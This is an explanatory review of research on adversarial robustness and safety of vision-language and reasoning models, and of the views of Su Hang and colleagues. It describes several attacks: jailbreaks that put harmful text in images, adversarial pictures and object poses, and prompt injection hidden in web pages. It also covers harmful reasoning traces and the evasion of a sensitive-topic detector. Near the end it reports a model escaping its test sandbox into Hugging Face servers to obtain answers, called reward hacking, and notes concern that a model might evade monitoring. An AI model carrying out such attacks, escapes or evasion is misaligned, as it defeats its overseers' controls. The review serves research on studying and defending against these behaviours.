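Adding an unrelated picture made LLaVA-NeXT refuse only half as often. The researchers blame multimodal training, which concentrates on skills like reading the text in a picture and can weaken the language model's earlier safety training.

Their best evidence is a comparison of two models built on the same language model, Llama 2. MiniGPT-4 leaves Llama 2 unchanged, while mPLUG-Owl2 trains it further. mPLUG-Owl2 was much better at identifying risks in pictures, with 81% accuracy against 43%. But it was also easier to misuse. When the harmful request was text inside a picture, the attack succeeded 34.5% of the time against mPLUG-Owl2 and 1.5% of the time against MiniGPT-4. The two models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

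Adversarial examples worked on most of the models, usually cutting accuracy at naming simple objects from above 90% to below 20%. CogVLM and InternVL-Chat, which both have large, unusual vision encoders, held up much better. The researchers warn that this protection can disappear once an attacker includes such an encoder among the surrogate models. The two models may have been hard to attack mainly because their encoders were unfamiliar, and the same could be true of closed commercial systems.

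Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Trust in Multimodal Large Language Models*, extended the benchmark to 30 models. GPT-4V came first with an average of 78.28 out of 100, ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 76.70 and GPT-4o with 76.61. The lowest score was 39.91. More capable models tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.69, but GPT-4o scored below the older GPT-4V, so a newer model isn't always more trustworthy by this measure. GPT-4 graded some of the open-ended answers, which may have favored the closely related GPT-4V, although its ratings agreed well with human ones on a sample (a correlation of 0.91).

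The 2025 paper also compares eight existing methods for making models more trustworthy, and none of them helped in every respect. Methods for reducing made-up facts did not make models safer, and training a model to refuse harmful requests often made it less helpful. The researchers then rewrote an existing set of safety examples so that each answer begins with reasoning about the risk, and replaced the vision encoder with an adversarially trained one. Together, these changes raised the score of LLaVA-1.5, an open model, from 48.45 to 69.66, the highest of any open model in the comparison. The gain is large, but the same group designed both the test and the remedy, and many of the safety, fairness and privacy tasks reward refusals.

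### Objects at unusual angles

In *AdvDreamer Unveils*, Ruan, Liu and colleagues (2024), with Su as sixth of eight authors, looked for object positions and angles that confuse vision-language models. These can cause trouble for a robot or a self-driving car without any attacker, for instance when an object has fallen over, whereas adding noise to a picture requires access to the file.

The program starts from a single photograph. It cuts out the main object, builds a 3D model of it, moves the model, and puts it back into the scene with suitable shadows. Six numbers describe the move: three for rotation, two for shift, and one for size. The program tries a batch of moves and keeps the ones that make a vision encoder least likely to match the picture to its correct label. It then tries a new batch close to those. A separate network, trained on 120,000 scored pictures, steers the search away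 from results that look unnatural.

The paper's results for three sizes of OpenCLIP, an open model that matches pictures to labels, bear directly on the question of scale.

| Parameters | Original pictures | Random moves | Worst move found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 149 million | 98.0% | 62.6% | 18.0% |
| 428 million | 94.4% | 61.7% | 15.3% |
| 2.5 billion | 96.4% | 63.5% | 18.7% |

The largest model has about 17 times as many parameters as the smallest, and it's no more robust.

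Ruan and colleagues also tested GPT-4o on pictures made using an open encoder. Its accuracy on questions about the pictures fell from 75.4% to 50.3%. Random moves alone lowered it to 56.3%, so most of the drop didn't depend on finding an especially bad angle.

The errors on the edited pictures might come from the editing rather than the angle. Even with the network that checks for naturalness, the pictures scored only 2.52 out of 5 for realism. The researchers therefore took 12 real objects from homes and streets, placed them in the positions the program had found, and filmed them. OpenCLIP's accuracy was 51.3% on the 3,807 video frames, compared with 100% with the objects in their normal positions and 0% on the edited pictures. LLaVA-1.5 fell from 83.3% to 33.6% on multiple-choice questions. The problem therefore also occurs with real objects, but OpenCLIP's accuracy fell only about half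 as far as it did on the edited pictures. The test also covered only 12 objects, which is a small sample despite the number of frames.

On a benchmark made from 215 of the hardest pictures, most of the 13 models tested scored below 50%, and Claude 3 scored 30%.

### Longer reasoning as a defence

OpenAI tested the robustness of its o1 model with the altered pictures from the Bard study, as Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) report in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*. Tsinghua University's page on Yinpeng Dong also says that OpenAI used his work to test o1, but it credits the momentum attack.

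o1 is a reasoning model, which means that it writes out intermediate steps before it answers. The OpenAI researchers let a version of o1 that accepts pictures reason for different lengths of time, and asked it to choose the right label for each picture. Its accuracy on the altered pictures rose steadily with more reasoning. Accuracy on the unaltered versions rose too, so part of the gain may simply be that o1 gets better at recognising things. The pictures had also been designed to fool Bard. The test therefore doesn't show how o1 would do against an attack aimed at o1 itself.

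Zaremba and colleagues also write that larger training runs, without adversarial training, have brought "limited (if any)" improvements in adversarial robustness. They thought that giving models more time to reason might work better, and most of their experiments tested this on text.

In one experiment, researchers hid instructions in web pages that o1 had to read. With enough reasoning, the attack's success rate fell to zero in most settings. In another, 40 people tried to get o1-preview, an early version of o1, to break its content rules. The participants needed an average of 11.0 attempts at the lowest level of reasoning and 22.6 at the highest, though the averages for the three levels in between hardly differed.

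Extra reasoning didn't help when the rules were unclear. An attacker could reword a harmful request until answering it no longer clearly broke a rule, and this worked at every level of reasoning. Attacks were also usually more successful when the model spent far more time on a question than was normal for its setting, apparently because it had got stuck in unproductive loops.

*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra reasoning improves robustness more in models that are already fairly robust, for example after adversarial training. If so, reasoning would supplement adversarial training rather than replace it.

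Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, confirmed that smaller open models also become more robust when they reason for longer. But OpenAI's experiments had judged only the final answer. When Wu and colleagues assumed that an attacker could also see the intermediate steps, more reasoning made the models consistently less robust. This can happen because longer reasoning has more places where harmful content could appear. For example, if each paragraph independently has a 1% chance of containing something harmful, the chance that at least one does is about 10% for ten paragraphs and 63% for a hundred.

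A reasoning model may work out the details of a harmful request before refusing it, which gives those details to anyone who can read the reasoning. *Chain of Risk* tests 15 reasoning models, some open and some available only through their companies' interfaces, and scores the reasoning and the answer separately against the same twenty safety principles. It describes harmful reasoning behind a safe-looking answer as a problem that tests miss when they check only the answer.

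In *AdvChain*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe a "snowball effect" in models given safety training on written-out reasoning. A small error early in the reasoning grows with each step, until the model either complies with a harmful request or refuses too much. They attribute this to training models to imitate examples, which suggests that models also need practice recovering from their own mistakes.

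## What Su Hang has said about safe AI, 2020 to 2026

Su's public record on safe AI consists mainly of papers. General web searches in Chinese turn up no lectures, interviews or panel remarks by him on the subject. The essay *迈向第三代人工智能* ("Toward the third generation of artificial intelligence"; Zhang, Zhu and Su, 2020) comes closest to a broad statement of his views. It argues that AI has had two generations so far, that neither can become reliable on its own, and that a third should combine them.

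Su is the third author. The first author, Zhang Bo (张钹), helped to found AI research in China and led Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, Zhang often talks about AI in terms of these three generations, so the overall scheme is probably his. The passages on robustness and explainability draw heavily on papers that Su co-wrote.

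### Knowledge and data

The first generation of AI represented knowledge as symbols and reasoned about them with rules. One example is Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997. Its rules came from 700,000 master games and many endgames, and its builders adjusted 6,000 parameters while masters played against it. People can follow such a program's reasoning because each symbol has a meaning and complex expressions are made of simple ones. But these programs only handle well-defined problems with complete information, and people have to supply most of the knowledge. Su and his co-authors compare writing down common sense to a Manhattan Project.

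The second generation learns from data. By the authors' figures, AlphaGo Zero learned Go from about 100 million games against itself, while people have played about 30 million in the game's history. By 2015, image classifiers had an error rate of 3.57% on ImageNet, compared with 5.1% for people, and they didn't need a description of what a dog looks like to recognize one.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect this to work. Training searches through the functions f_θ that a network can represent for the one with the lowest average loss:

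f* = arg min E[ℓ(f_θ(x), y)]

x is an input, y its correct label and ℓ the loss. As the number of examples grows, f* approaches the true relation between inputs and labels, provided the choice of network and loss doesn't depend on the data and the examples are complete and free of noise.

### Why adversarial examples count as evidence

Real data are never complete or free of noise, and Zhang and colleagues use adversarial examples to show how badly such data can mislead a network. Inception v3 classified a photograph of the Alps correctly with 94.39% confidence. After ten steps of the group's momentum attack, the picture looked the same to a person, but the network classified it as a dog with 99.99% confidence. They take this as a sign that deep learning has reached a bottleneck, and give two explanations.

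The first is overfitting, in which a network that is too complex learns the noise in the data as well as the pattern. The second is that networks learn fragments that recur in many pictures, whether or not they are meaningful parts of an object. In VGG-16, an older image classifier, one neuron responded most strongly to a detail of a bird's head. Adversarial pictures of people, beer bottles and horses contained fragments that activated the same neuron, and the network classified the pictures as birds.

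The second explanation is more convincing. A network that had overfitted would also do badly on new, unaltered photographs, and these classifiers do well on them. But if a network relies on fragments, a change that means nothing to a person can greatly affect its output. One neuron is only an illustration, though, and a weakness in image classifiers is thin evidence for a bottleneck in deep learning as a whole.

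### Two routes to a third generation

The third generation would use knowledge, data, algorithms and computing power together. The authors describe two ways to do this.

In the dual-space model, one part of the system works with vectors (lists of numbers), as neural networks do, and another works with symbols. The vectors correspond to perception in the brain and the symbols to thought. The system first turns a picture's vectors into symbols for meaningful parts, such as "leg", "head" and "tail". It combines these into "dog" and can then reason about dogs. Knowledge in the symbolic part also guides how the system processes the picture. For everyday concepts such as eating and sleeping, the authors think pictures aren't enough and a machine would have to learn by acting in its environment.

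The authors expect this model to solve poor robustness at the root. It might help with the Alps picture, because a system that checked for a dog's parts would find no legs or tail, and an attacker would have to fake all of them consistently. But a neural network would probably still have to detect the parts, and the attacker could target that step, so that the symbolic half reasoned correctly from false symbols.

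Nobody had built such a system when the essay appeared. In one attempt, the team trained a network on pictures with simple backgrounds and got neurons that responded to the outlines of whole faces, cars, elephants and birds. The network couldn't yet break an object down into parts.

The single-space model keeps everything as vectors, which computers process faster. Words therefore need converting first. One method, called skip-gram, gives every word w a vector v_w and adjusts the vectors so that the words c that occur near w in real text get a high probability:

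p(c | w) = exp(v_c · v_w) / Σ exp(v_c′ · v_w)

The sum covers all candidate words c′. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so the vectors carry some meaning.

The essay's example comes from a 2018 paper that Su co-wrote on answering textbook questions. The system receives a diagram, a passage about the movement of tectonic plates, and the question of how many types of layers lie below the continental crust. The choices are 1, 2 and 3. The system

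1. turns the words and the diagram into vectors;
2. picks out keywords, such as "crust" and "layers";
3. uses the keywords to find the relevant part of the diagram;
4. merges the vectors from the text and the diagram;
5. compares the result with the vector for each choice and returns the closest, which is 2.

The paper acknowledges that such systems did only slightly better than guessing on multiple-choice questions. Words lose much of their meaning when they are converted to vectors, and the vectors from pictures contain little meaning to begin with.

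Part of the remedy is to put human knowledge into the training. In an earlier paper on explainable networks, Su, Dong, Zhu and others added a second term to the loss:

L = −log p(y | x, h) + λ · L_I(φ(x), s)

The first term penalises wrong answers. The second penalises the network when its internal features φ(x) don't match s, a set of topics extracted from text that people wrote about the same material. The weight λ sets how much the second term counts. If the text is about a dog, for instance, the features should reflect that. The aim is to let people trace a decision back to features they understand.

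However, the defences the authors describe against attacks make little use of knowledge. One is the group's noise-removing network from the NIPS 2017 competition, which they praise without mentioning that the group's later attack usually got past it. The other trains several networks to agree on the correct class and disagree about the rest. For a cat picture, one network might have "dog" as its second choice and another "frog", which makes it harder for a single change to the picture to fool both. The authors concede that new attacks soon break many defences. They blame this partly on deep learning's lack of understanding, but report no experiment in which added knowledge protects a model from an attack.

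They also acknowledge that too little is known about the brain to be sure of the dual-space model, and that nobody can say how far better algorithms will take the single-space one. They therefore recommend pursuing both and eventually joining them in a "triple-space" model, in which word vectors link pictures and symbols.

### The essay after large models

The claim about a bottleneck has not held up well. The Chinese version treated models with billions or even hundreds of billions of parameters as a problem because, when data are limited, many such models fit the training data equally well but then differ widely on new data. The English version, Zhang, Zhu and Su's *Toward the third generation artificial intelligence* (2023), adds references on adaptive attacks but none on large language models. By then these models were improving quickly, largely because of their size. *亦正亦邪大模型* (2024),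 the introduction to a set of Chinese papers on large models and their risks, describes abilities that jump once data and parameters pass a threshold, and notes that GPT-4 reached human level in many professional exams.

Most of this progress came along the single-space route. Multimodal models get their knowledge of the world from training data, without a separate store of symbols. They now routinely answer questions about textbook diagrams, which the system in the essay could not do.

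The prediction that robustness would remain a problem was correct, though. The group's attacks on commercial chatbots in 2023 showed this, and in later tests larger vision models were no more robust than small ones. Yinpeng Dong says in DeepTech's interview *对话清华董胤蓬* (2026) that the group expected the 2023 result. Large models still learn the statistics of their data, as small ones do, so he saw no reason why size alone should make them robust.

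None of this shows that symbols would help. The closest thing to support for the essay is that some models become more robust when they reason for longer, since the intermediate steps are words, which are symbols. But the same network generates those steps and has no separate body of knowledge to check them against.

In *人工智能韧性研究现状及展望*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) review research on AI resilience, which includes recovering from an attack as well as resisting it. They conclude that large models get too little attention and that tests lack realistic settings.

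### Security and safety

The essay calls for AI that is 安全 (anquan), a word that means both "security" and "safety". Security is protection against people who intend harm, while safety also covers accidents and harm a system causes through its own behaviour. The essay's English abstract translates the word as "safe", but "secure" would be closer in the passage on robustness, which is about malicious attacks and how to defend against them.

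Other documents use the word more broadly. The industry commitment framework in Wang's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) has "Security" in its English title, but its commitments also cover risks from frontier AI, the most capable models.

In 2020 it wasn't settled whether adversarial examples belonged under 安全 (safety or security). That April, the Chinese seminar series VALSE asked a panel at its webinar *对抗攻击与防御* (2020) ("Adversarial attacks and defences") whether such attacks were a matter of 安全 or of robustness in machine learning. Dong told DeepTech that when he began, he and his colleagues didn't think of adversarial examples as a security problem. They were curious why a network that was supposed to resemble the brain behaved so differently from a person.

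Su's statements mostly concern security in this narrower sense. His later joint work also covers safety, including harmful output and errors that occur without an attacker, and his ITU biography lists "AI safety" as one of his fields. The essay briefly discusses whether machines could be conscious, but it doesn't cover AI that deceives people or escapes their control.

### Dong and Zhang on later risks

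Those are now among Dong's main concerns. In the July 2026 interview, he divided his and his colleagues' research into four phases.

| Period | Main subject, according to Dong |
|---|---|
| 2017 to about 2020 | Making adversarial examples, defending against them and measuring robustness |
| 2020 to 2022 | Attacks in the physical world, for example on face recognition and self-driving cars |
| From 2022–2023 | Large models, at first mainly whether their output was harmful |
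| 2025 to 2026 | Agents, which can use tools and do irreversible damage, and risks from the most capable models |

Dong uses "loss of control" to mean that neither people nor monitoring systems can restrain what a model does, and that control is hard to regain afterwards. He said that no frontier model had shown signs of complete loss of control, but that early signs, such as deception, deserved study. His group wants to know which abilities would make loss of control possible, whether anyone would notice it, and whether a model that detects monitoring would try to escape the monitoring.

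He also discussed a case OpenAI had disclosed on 22 July. During an internal test, a model broke out of its isolated environment and into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to get the answers. Dong called this reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. The model had treated the restrictions as obstacles to its task. This differs from adversarial examples, because nobody had tampered with the model's input.

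Dong thinks it is hard to make a model safe without making it less useful. When Anthropic's Fable 5 detects a question on a sensitive subject, it falls back to a less capable mode. He called this a compromise with obvious limits, because it also affects ordinary questions about biology or algorithms, and some people can still get around the detector. Su may not share these views.

Zhang Bo has made broader statements about risk. He said in a 2022 speech that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary" (Logogram's translation), and he has also warned of "catastrophic consequences" if AI develops subjective consciousness. He is chief scientist at RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has some incentive to emphasise such dangers.
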